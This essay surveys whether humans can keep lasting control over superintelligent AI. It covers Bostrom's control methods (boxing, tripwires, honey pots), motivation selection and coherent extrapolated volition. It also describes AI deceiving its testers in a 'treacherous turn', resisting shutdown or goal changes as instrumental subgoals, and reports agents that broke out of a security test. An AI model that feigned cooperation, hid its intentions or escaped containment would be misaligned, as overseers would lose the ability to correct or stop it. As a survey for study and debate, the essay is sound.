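# Can humans keep permanent control over AI that surpasses them in every cognitive domain, and what can preparation achieve?

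## What would it mean for people to stay dominant over a more capable AI?

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of how people could keep authority over machines that think better than they do. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, including gorillas. He says people are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, and will therefore have to find a way of "retaining power, forever" over machines much more powerful than they are.

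In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, before the field was called artificial intelligence, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He said little about how this would happen, though he mentioned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. Russell believes Turing had in mind machines that pursue fixed objectives that people have specified badly. In a BBC broadcast the same year, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but historians still disagree about how much irony he intended.

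Russell defines power, for machines of the kind most developers build, as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Taken literally, this definition makes human dominance over a more powerful machine nearly contradictory, because a machine that people can always stop is not the more powerful party. People might still stay in control if greater intelligence does not bring greater power, because they keep something the machine cannot get around. Or the machine might want people to have the final say, and so not compete with them for control. Most proposals for lasting control rely on one or both of these hopes.

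### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every cognitive domain. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) pairs this with an older definition by the statistician I. J. Good, whose "ultraintelligent" machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. The small difference between "all" and "virtually every" matters here because a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could still do a few things worse than people, and people could conceivably hold on to power through one of them.

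Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only much faster. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints, Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, to which a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to fall to the carpet. At a million times human speed, such a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These speeds would make it hard for a person to supervise the mind. If a person needs one second to reach a switch, the 10,000-fold mind has the equivalent of nearly three hours to think, and it would experience about 190 years between weekly review meetings.

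A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. Companies and governments are familiar examples, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that they move slowly compared with the individuals inside them. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. The forms suit different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually produce the others, so in the long run their reach is the same. Machines also start with physical advantages. Their components run ten million times faster than neurons, the size of a skull doesn't limit how many they can have, and anyone with access can edit and copy their software.

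Russell argues that there will be "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because its capabilities do not lie along one scale. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. Russell expects that by the time AI systems are general enough to compare with people overall, their speed, memory and capacity for input will already have put them far ahead in many areas, so the comparison will mean little. People therefore can't count on a clear signal that control has become harder. They will probably be supervising systems that outperform them at some of the supervised work well before any system meets Bostrom's definition.

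### Four different claims about control

When people ask whether humans can "stay in control", they may be asking about an AI, its aims, humanity, or whoever owns the AI.

Control of an AI is the ability to direct, correct and stop it. Alignment is the degree to which its aims match what people want. Either can exist without the other. A badly aligned system is under control if it is restricted tightly enough, at least while the restrictions hold. A well-aligned system might do what people would wish even if no one could stop it, but people's safety would then depend on its aims being right and staying right.

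Dominance is a wider idea. It is people's continuing collective ability to decide what happens, including to overrule, change or switch off AI systems. Every AI in the world could obey its owner while humanity as a whole had less and less influence over events, if the owners were caught in a competition that none of them could risk leaving. A small group could also fully control a superintelligence while everyone else had no say. Russell suggests that corporations, elites or countries may hoard the technology, and he is not hopeful about stopping a malicious person who deploys a system without safeguards.

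These claims are easily confused, even in Bostrom's own wording of the control problem. Rudnick quotes him as asking how a project's sponsor can ensure that the project produces "a superintelligence that would realize the sponsor's goals". By that wording, a sponsor with monstrous goals would have solved the problem if its superintelligence realized them. Rudnick accepts this implication and treats the problem as one of controlling a superintelligence for any purpose at all. Such a solution would secure humanity's dominance only if somebody had also decided who the sponsor would be.

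### Setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on loss of control for never defining control. It defines being in control as being able to choose plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them, where the outcome is not inevitable, or "set and get goals" for short. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, or a lottery win, which no honest player can bring about reliably.

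The condition about foregone conclusions matters a good deal in the most optimistic scenario. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence made everyone prosperous and would have done so whatever people chose to do. On this definition, people would not control their prosperity, because it would not depend on their choices. The AI would be aligned, but people would not be dominant over it. Whether they should mind is a separate question, and people disagree about it.

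Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, which they draw largely from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation.

- Whoever is in control has to be able to set goals and go on re-setting them as circumstances and wishes change. This may be a person, a firm or something as loose as a research community.
- There has to be a working control loop: sensing what is going on, deciding, intervening, and then sensing again to learn what the intervention did.
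- The means have to be equal to the disturbances, a condition that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby named requisite variety. A heating system too weak for a blizzard fails it, and so does one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year.
- Where the system contains parts with goals of their own, those goals have to fit the goals of the whole well enough at the places where they meet.

Alignment is therefore part of control. But Chin and colleagues point out that aligning a part of the system with the goals of the whole usually limits what that part can do, so a manager who wants capable subordinates has to leave them some room to go wrong.

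On this account, a system's capacity counts only to the extent that the system will actually use it. If hospitals, banks and the electricity grid all ran on one AI, for example, a government might be technically able to shut it down but never dare to. The government would then have the requisite variety in theory but not in practice.

Each of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence would make these requirements hard to meet in a different way. People would observe a very fast machine too rarely to correct it in time. A large enough collective could do more things at once than anyone could watch. Superior quality may be the worst case, because a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which Chin and colleagues rely on, states that a good regulator must have a good model of whatever it regulates. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that even experts typically cannot say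 which patterns a machine-learning system has found in its data. It would be much harder to model a mind whose reasoning people could not follow even when it was explained to them. Still, the model has to capture only the features that matter for control, and the number of those features depends on what people are trying to control.

People can give up control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes and schedules and perhaps offers a bonus for hitting a target. The company does not control how a driver handles the truck or unloads the parcels, but as long as the parcels arrive, it has lost nothing it cares about at the higher level. If bad weather closes the road, the company can send the goods another way, or cancel the run if it is no longer worth the money. But if only the drivers still understood the delivery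 network, and the managers could merely approve whatever the drivers proposed, the company would have lost control at the higher level too, where the loss matters.

People would have less leverage over a superintelligence than the company has over its drivers, since the company can offer them pay and threaten to dismiss them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rudnick cites, doubted that people could impose any penalty on an advanced digital mind for breaking a promise, because it could keep copies of itself in many places. A contract with such a mind would depend almost entirely on whether the mind wanted to honour it.

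Thinking of control in levels at least avoids demanding absolute control, which Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has. They argue that no goal is certain, no control loop runs perfectly, no system has an answer to every disturbance, and anyone who delegates work also hands over some power. Other writers go further and say that humanity cannot lose control of AI because it never had any, or that control over complex societies is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply to the second claim that someone who can observe a system and reliably nudge it towards a chosen outcome is in control "imperfectly, but meaningfully". That seems right, although it is easier to defend for a delivery company than for eight billion people who have no common procedure for choosing goals.

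People could remain dominant while leaving nearly all operational choices to machines, provided they could still change the machines' top-level goals and make the change last. Approving every decision would not keep them dominant if they could no longer realistically refuse. Russell's "forever" makes dominance harder to maintain, because even a small yearly chance of losing the ability to change those goals adds up.

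### How near AI is in December 2026

No publicly available AI system yet exceeds people in virtually every domain, but the best ones exceed them in some. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks it first of 74 models on a broad index of capability, with 65 points against a median of 40 for comparable models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the underlying model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check each step.

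Other results are less striking. The model is slow compared with its rivals at its maximum setting. Artificial Analysis measured about 44 minutes per task in the index, and nearly four minutes before an answer begins to appear. In robotics, Anthropic reports "substantial progress" on evaluations, a more modest claim than the one about black holes.

Russell's account of uneven capabilities fairly accurately describes a system that can formalise a famous proof in little more than a day but is still developing in robotics. His 2022 description of language models as brittle and often "parrot-like" is less accurate now. The remaining gaps give people some leverage over AI for now, since a machine that needs people to do physical work still depends on them for a great deal. But these gaps are a poor basis for permanent control because developers are working to close them.

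## Does greater intelligence bring power over those who have less?

The best-known argument that greater intelligence brings power concerns gorillas. They are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on human decisions than on their own actions. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concludes that humanity would come to depend in the same way on machines that surpassed it in general intelligence. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in a Cato Institute review, he says that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future except the one people allow them.

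The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent, and not because of some other advantage.
2. A comparable gap in intelligence would give machines comparable power over humans.
3. People will build machines whose intelligence greatly exceeds their own.
4. Those machines will therefore have power over humans, unless people find a way to prevent it.

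The argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligence explains human dominance. If something else explains it, the history of gorillas gives no reason to expect more intelligent machines to gain power over humans. Bostrom points out that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but this leaves open explanations other than intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), observe that modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this enormous growth in power to knowledge and technology.

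Bostrom partly agrees. He writes elsewhere that human brains are responsible for complex social organisation and for the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances. On this account, intelligence brings power indirectly, by letting a species build up the things that bring power. A large gap in intelligence then seems necessary but not sufficient for the kind of dominance humans have over gorillas. It explains why gorillas will never run a sawmill, but humans were far more intelligent than gorillas for many thousands of years before they built one.

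Early humans started from nothing, but Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills. Such a system would not automatically have land, factories or legal authority, and much of the dispute is about how hard those would be to get.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because people let them. So a machine could gain power over people without being better at everything. Russell's reply does not specify which abilities matter for power or how many of them a machine would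 need.

### How a machine could get from intelligence to power

The gorilla comparison also leaves out what a machine would want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, addressed this with two theses about goals.

According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have great skill of this kind and use it only to count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

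Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom does not have to deny this, because by intelligence he means something narrower than full rationality. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Similarly, a machine might lack the ability to recognise moral truths and still be extremely good at getting things done. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a somewhat narrower version of Bostrom's thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goals are physically possible as well as mathematically conceivable.

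The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which goals a particular training method will produce. Bostrom notes that it may be hard to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. He also allows a few exceptions to the thesis, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death. It is also more likely to succeed if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to resist changes to it. More intelligence, better technology and more resources would usually help too, so it would usually have a reason to seek them, even if it isn't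 greedy.

Bostrom qualifies this as well. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may find that expanding takes more resources than it is worth. An agent might even change its own final goals so that others would trust its promises. But an agent with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources even after reaching it. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could seek more resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

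Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that a machine might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 people proved it with the help of AI, without any machine taking over those resources. This counts against a crude version of instrumental convergence, in which every hard problem leads to a grab for resources. It counts less against Bostrom's version, since a grab makes sense only for a system that could succeed at it and has no easier way to get its result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test worked to improve their internet access partly because it might be useful later, which is some evidence for instrumental convergence.

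A machine with reasons to take resources would still have to get them from eight billion people. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to shape the future as it preferred. If no serious rival or opposition remained, it would be what he calls a singleton, an agent that can determine global policy by itself.

The value of a head start depends on how fast capabilities are growing. If capabilities double every year, a project six months ahead of its rivals is about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. An AI that could improve its own design might speed up growth in this way and turn an ordinary commercial lead into an overwhelming one.

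In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who doubts that growth could stay so fast. Naam writes that a superintelligent AI might design a faster processor in an instant, but someone would then have to manufacture it in a plant that needs a lot of energy, materials from all over the world and highly specialised equipment. This is a serious obstacle to rapid improvement in hardware, but less of one to better algorithms, which can make an AI faster on the chips it already has.

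Software would have other advantages besides speed. Bostrom thinks advanced agents might be able to copy themselves, swap memories and download skills. Losing one copy would matter little to a system that cared only about its goal, because the other copies could carry on. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expects that an AI will eventually be able to imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. Together they would do a quadrillion years of human thinking every year, more than 100,000 times as much as everyone now alive could do.

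Copies might also coordinate better than people. Bostrom suggests that agents could enforce deals among themselves if they could change their own goals and let others see the change. Human conspirators cannot do this, and their distrust of one another has always helped governments.

### Does intelligence come with a drive to dominate?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They say the confusion is natural because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors and helped them reproduce. AI did not go through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

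Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, frequently fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males occasionally fight. Intelligence presumably does not explain these differences between the sexes, and Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone does. They add that even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

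Pinker makes much the same argument. He compares the fear of AI takeover to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He says a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so altruistic that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to crave power as some people do. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who also warns against attributing human drives to machines. Pinker's claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker and Bostrom disagree about instrumental convergence. Russell tells Pinker and LeCun that a machine will acquire a desire for self-preservation as a subgoal of any objective it has, whether or not anyone builds it in. The treatment of gorillas seems to support Russell.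 People who clear a forest because they want farmland need no wish to dominate the gorillas in it.

Russell's "any objective" goes too far, though, because a system that answers one question and then stops has little reason to preserve itself. Bostrom claims only that these reasons hold for many agents in a wide range of situations, and he derives self-preservation from goals that extend into the future. How strongly these reasons apply therefore depends largely on whether developers build AI that pursues open-ended goals over long periods. They have a commercial reason to do so, since such systems could take over more of their customers' work.

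Pinker has a better argument about competence. He finds it absurd that people could be gifted enough to design an omnipotent AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. He also finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to see what people meant by an instruction. He thinks working out a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence.

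Pinker may well be right about understanding. But Russell, answering a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, says that a machine could know that its plan causes problems for humans and still not count them as problems, because its objective leaves out what those humans value. Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting supports Russell. If intelligence does not supply goals, a machine could understand what people want without wanting to give it to them.

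The argument from evolution also has an exception for AI that people shape themselves. *The Selfish Machine* describes optimists as holding that people might have reason to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but not one they made. An essay from Human Progress similarly describes AI as domesticated, because people shape it to be cooperative and safe, but warns against creating AI that evolves in uncontrolled competition. In practice, it may be hard to tell these two kinds of AI apart, because developers keep the systems that sell, and some customers may prefer an assistant that gets results to one that keeps asking permission.

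### Can people keep intelligence from becoming power?

Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that what matters for control is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. More capable AI systems might gain more power, and people might then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from gaining that power, whereas writers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that AI will gain it, and so try to make sure the AI's aims are good.

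Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI is a fairly ordinary engineering problem. An organisation can give each system only the access it needs, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. It can also audit systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, and install circuit breakers that halt operations when something crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main safeguard, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. An AI would also have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down long before it could run a factory.

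They also don't think there is any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They admit that in chess a human working with a machine can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves, but they say that chess, unlike most real work, rewards very fast calculation. When a task does need superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole.

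People also start out owning the land and the factories, writing the laws and holding the weapons. Pinker writes that without their cooperation, even an AI that sought power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". People are used to directing others who are cleverer than they are. In a post that Futurism quotes, LeCun points out that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers smarter than themselves. Brilliant physicists likewise pay taxes set by legislators who could not understand their research.

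*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes writers who assume that advanced AI will simply destroy human institutions. The criticism is aimed mainly at enthusiasts, but some pessimists make the same assumption. An argument that a more intelligent machine would take over the world leaves out a difficult step if it doesn't explain how the machine would gain control of the factories.

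Still, the obedience of clever people is weaker evidence than it looks. A physicist has one body, needs an income and can go to prison. The state that taxes the physicist also employs thousands of people who are roughly as intelligent. Under Bostrom's account of collective intelligence, a government may be more capable overall than any of its citizens, so the physicist may be obeying a greater intelligence.

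LeCun's leaders are a better example, because each of them may be less intelligent than their advisers. But a leader can compare advisers, dismiss any of them, and understand most of what they say if the advisers explain it. Institutions have only governed minds at about the human level. Their success shows that authority can survive a modest gap in intelligence, but it is little evidence of what would happen with a very large one.

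The idea that people with AI will always match AI alone also assumes that few important activities will turn out like chess, where the human partner adds almost nothing, and that the AI on the human team is helping. If people need one advanced system to understand what another is doing, and cannot tell whether the first is misleading them, having it may not make them much stronger.

Pinker is right that a machine would need human cooperation, at least at first. But companies already cooperate with AI willingly because it is profitable, and people could gradually lose influence this way without any machine seeking power. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to limit what AI may do, which works only as long as the people running them want those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission because control of weapons is one of humanity's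 main advantages.

### How far people are from the position of gorillas

To some extent, people can design AI, influence what it values, test it and stop its development, whereas gorillas could do none of this with early humans. The Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's book includes the concession that people have one advantage, which is that "we get to make the first move." AI also relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs, while humans never relied on gorillas for food.

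These large differences make the gorilla argument a poor prediction. It works better as a warning about what could happen if people wasted their advantages. Most of those advantages are greatest at the start. People can choose how to train a system before it becomes more capable than they are, and they can refuse to connect it to a factory before the factory depends on it. But designing a system does not guarantee control over it. Russell argues that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, so designers could give a machine a bad objective.

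### What evidence would tell the two views apart

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson was still asking whether AI is normal, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

The answer matters a good deal for control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics and say that if they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

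Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits everyone at both, so extra computation brings little benefit. Researchers can test these predictions. If AI working alone clearly beat the best human teams at both tasks, and human involvement made the results worse, the tasks would look more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

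Recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI builds a better successor, would be another test. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it would lead to superintelligence, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI and a better design cannot remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way. Observers could then check whether large jumps in capability quickly brought control over money, infrastructure and decisions, or whether the need for factories, regulators and customers delayed it.

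People disagree even about how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* counters that AI is more like search or the smartphone, which took off in years rather than decades, and that surveys of adults miss business use.

Experiments could also test whether a drive for power depends on evolution. Researchers could give agents many different goals, without rewarding them for survival or for gathering resources, and measure how often they resist shutdown or acquire more than they need. If these behaviors became more common as the agents became more capable, whatever their goals, that would support Bostrom and Russell. If the behaviors appeared only where training had rewarded them, that would favor Zador and LeCun's explanation.

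Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Bostrom imagines a machine that cooperates with people while this helps it calculate digits of pi, and destroys them once it expects that to yield more digits. Until then it would behave just like a safe machine. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine the inside of the system. If defenders could reliably read a system's goals there, they would learn more than they could from many years of good behaviour by machines too weak to take over.

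## What did Bostrom conclude about controlling a superintelligence?

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant that could help them build nests and protect them, leaving them free to relax. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful, one-eyed sparrow, suggests working out how to tame an owl before they bring one home. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should get the owl first and work out how to tame it later. Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends, but he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

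Bostrom concluded that people might restrain a superintelligence for a while, but in the end their safety would depend on what it wanted.

### Limiting what the machine can do

According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, anyone who sponsors a superintelligence faces two problems of trust. The sponsor has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, an old problem between employers and employees. The developers then have to get the machine to do what they want, which is a new problem. The blogger John Danaher points out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) that engineers would be creating the precursor to a superintelligence. Any control they built in would have to keep working as the machine outgrew them.

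Capability control is Bostrom's term for limiting what an AI is able to do. It has four main forms:

- Boxing keeps the machine's contact with the outside world to a minimum. It can't remove all contact, because a machine that nobody can hear from is useless, and every answer it gives is a chance to influence the person reading it.
- Incentive methods arrange the machine's surroundings so that cooperation pays. Developers might reward it with cryptographic tokens that it can't forge, or make it value later rewards so little that a long plot isn't worth the immediate risk of discovery.
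- Stunting limits the machine's abilities or its information. Developers would find it hard to choose the right amount, since a machine weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little data.
- Tripwires are tests that the machine doesn't know about, which shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Developers can combine them with "honey pots", tempting opportunities to misbehave.

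In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2013), Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue against relying on confinement for long. Confinement sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and they think people shouldn't be confident of winning. Also, if one team has built and confined a superintelligence, other teams are probably close behind, and they may be less careful, especially if governments are racing to be first. This second problem is harder to answer, because even perfect confinement of one machine would not stop other teams from building their own. Muehlhauser and Bostrom therefore regard confinement as an extra precaution to use while developing a safe AI.

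In a mostly favourable review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, the science writer Brian Clegg thinks Bostrom's book pays too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, replies that people would struggle to switch off even the internet, which has no will of its own, and that a superintelligence would expect the attempt and prepare for it. He doubts that other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck.

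This reply applies only if the machine has already escaped. Clegg's plan could work on a machine that was still in one building and had no human helpers. But boxing has already failed in a much easier case, when OpenAI agents well short of superintelligence broke out of a security test in July 2026.

Temporary control may still be worth a lot, depending on how people use the time it gives them. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that a restrained AI might be almost as useful as one that shared people's goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

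### Shaping what it wants

Bostrom calls the alternative "motivation selection", which means shaping what an AI wants to do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four types: direct specification, domesticity, augmentation and indirect normativity.

Direct specification means writing down the machine's goal or the rules it must follow. This is difficult because the programmers may leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that human values have 245 components and that programmers copy only the first ten into the machine's utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. The machine would then ignore the other 235, and might, for example, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

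*Superintelligence 14*, another of the reading-group guides, compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, but notes that people disagree about whether values are so fragile. The famous failures come from a few people thinking for a short time, and nobody knows how well a thousand researchers would do in a decade.

Domesticity means giving the machine only modest aims. Bostrom thinks this would be easier than specifying human values directly. That surprised one commenter on *Superintelligence 14*, because Bostrom had also argued that a machine with a modest goal, such as making a few paperclips, could seek unlimited resources. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, perhaps a computer emulation of a decent person's brain, and makes it more intelligent. Another commenter objects that large enhancements might change a person's character dramatically,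 as brain injuries can.

All of these methods are hard, but if one worked, people would not have to outwit the machine forever. That is why Bostrom thinks control must eventually depend on the machine's motivation. The most ambitious method is indirect normativity, in which the machine works out what its goals should be.

### The treacherous turn

Developers may not be able to learn what a machine wants by watching it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario in which this approach fails. Driverless vehicles and military drones have occasional accidents, which become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, where it cooperates more as its intelligence grows. The researchers let it out, and it destroys them.

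Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. An AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, then acts on its own values without warning once it is strong enough. The lesson people drew from the cars was correct only for weak systems.

In the simplest case, a machine would pretend to be good until it could win. But a machine might also accept its own destruction if it expected its programmers to give its successor a similar goal. It could malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they believed they had learned something and trusted the next system more.

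A treacherous turn doesn't require early deception. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. An inspector who examined the AI's plans early on would have found nothing wrong, because the AI had not yet thought of the electrodes.

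More testing might not help. Suppose developers have 100 candidate systems, of which 50 are safe, 40 are unsafe and misbehave in tests, and 10 are unsafe but behave well until they are strong. Testing removes the 40. Of the 60 that pass, 10 are unsafe, or one in six, and repeating the same test won't change that proportion.

Danaher objects that if people take the possibility of a treacherous turn seriously, no evidence could ever rule one out, and an existing AI might already be hiding its intentions. This is a real weakness of the argument, but it applies mainly to evidence from ordinary good behaviour. A test is informative if unsafe systems fail it more often than safe ones do, and a convincing honey pot or a reliable way of reading a system's goals could be such a test. Bostrom doubts that reading an AI's thoughts would be enough, since a clever AI would expect this and hide them. Hiding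 them might be difficult for a machine that had only just become clever enough to see the need, so developers could have time to catch clumsy attempts.

### Letting the AI work out what people want

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that people shouldn't give a superintelligence all their current values even if they could. If the ancient Greeks had done this, their machines would have preserved the moral views of a society that accepted slavery. People today presumably have their own moral mistakes to outgrow. Bostrom (2006) had already suggested in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is an intellectual pursuit. With indirect normativity, people would try to use this ability by giving the machine a procedure for finding the right goal.

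The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. CEV applies this idea to humanity. The AI estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It then acts where those wishes agree.

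Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. CEV is only a starting point. If people's extrapolated wishes were for some other system, or for none, the AI would replace itself or switch itself off. Yudkowsky meant this to protect humanity from the programmers' mistakes and to avoid giving the programmers more say than anyone else.

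One worry is that nobody could check whether a superintelligence had read human desires correctly. A sceptical reviewer in Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* remarks that people would know it had only because it told them so. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* adds that some people want as many children as possible while others want an unspoiled environment, and that no extrapolation will fully reconcile them. Yudkowsky's rules would leave many such disputes for people to settle, but the AI would decide which ones.

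The computer scientist Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the CEV proposal, presents CEV as an option only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets, which makes CEV a poor choice for a first attempt.

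### Would people still be in command?

Yudkowsky says that when one person helps another, the helper should stop if the other has heard the argument and still says no. He doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence. CEV differs from human dominance because people's extrapolated wishes could override their actual ones. An AI might predict that people would want the final say and give it to them, but they would have it only because the AI's goals allowed it.

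Bostrom doesn't treat this as a defeat. Muehlhauser and Bostrom begin by saying that humans will not always steer the future, and ask how to prepare for the change. Bostrom doesn't think humans are steering it now either. He compares humanity to a school bus full of quarrelling children, accelerating down a mountain road with no driver. On this view, the future can go well without humans in command, but only if the superintelligence has good goals.

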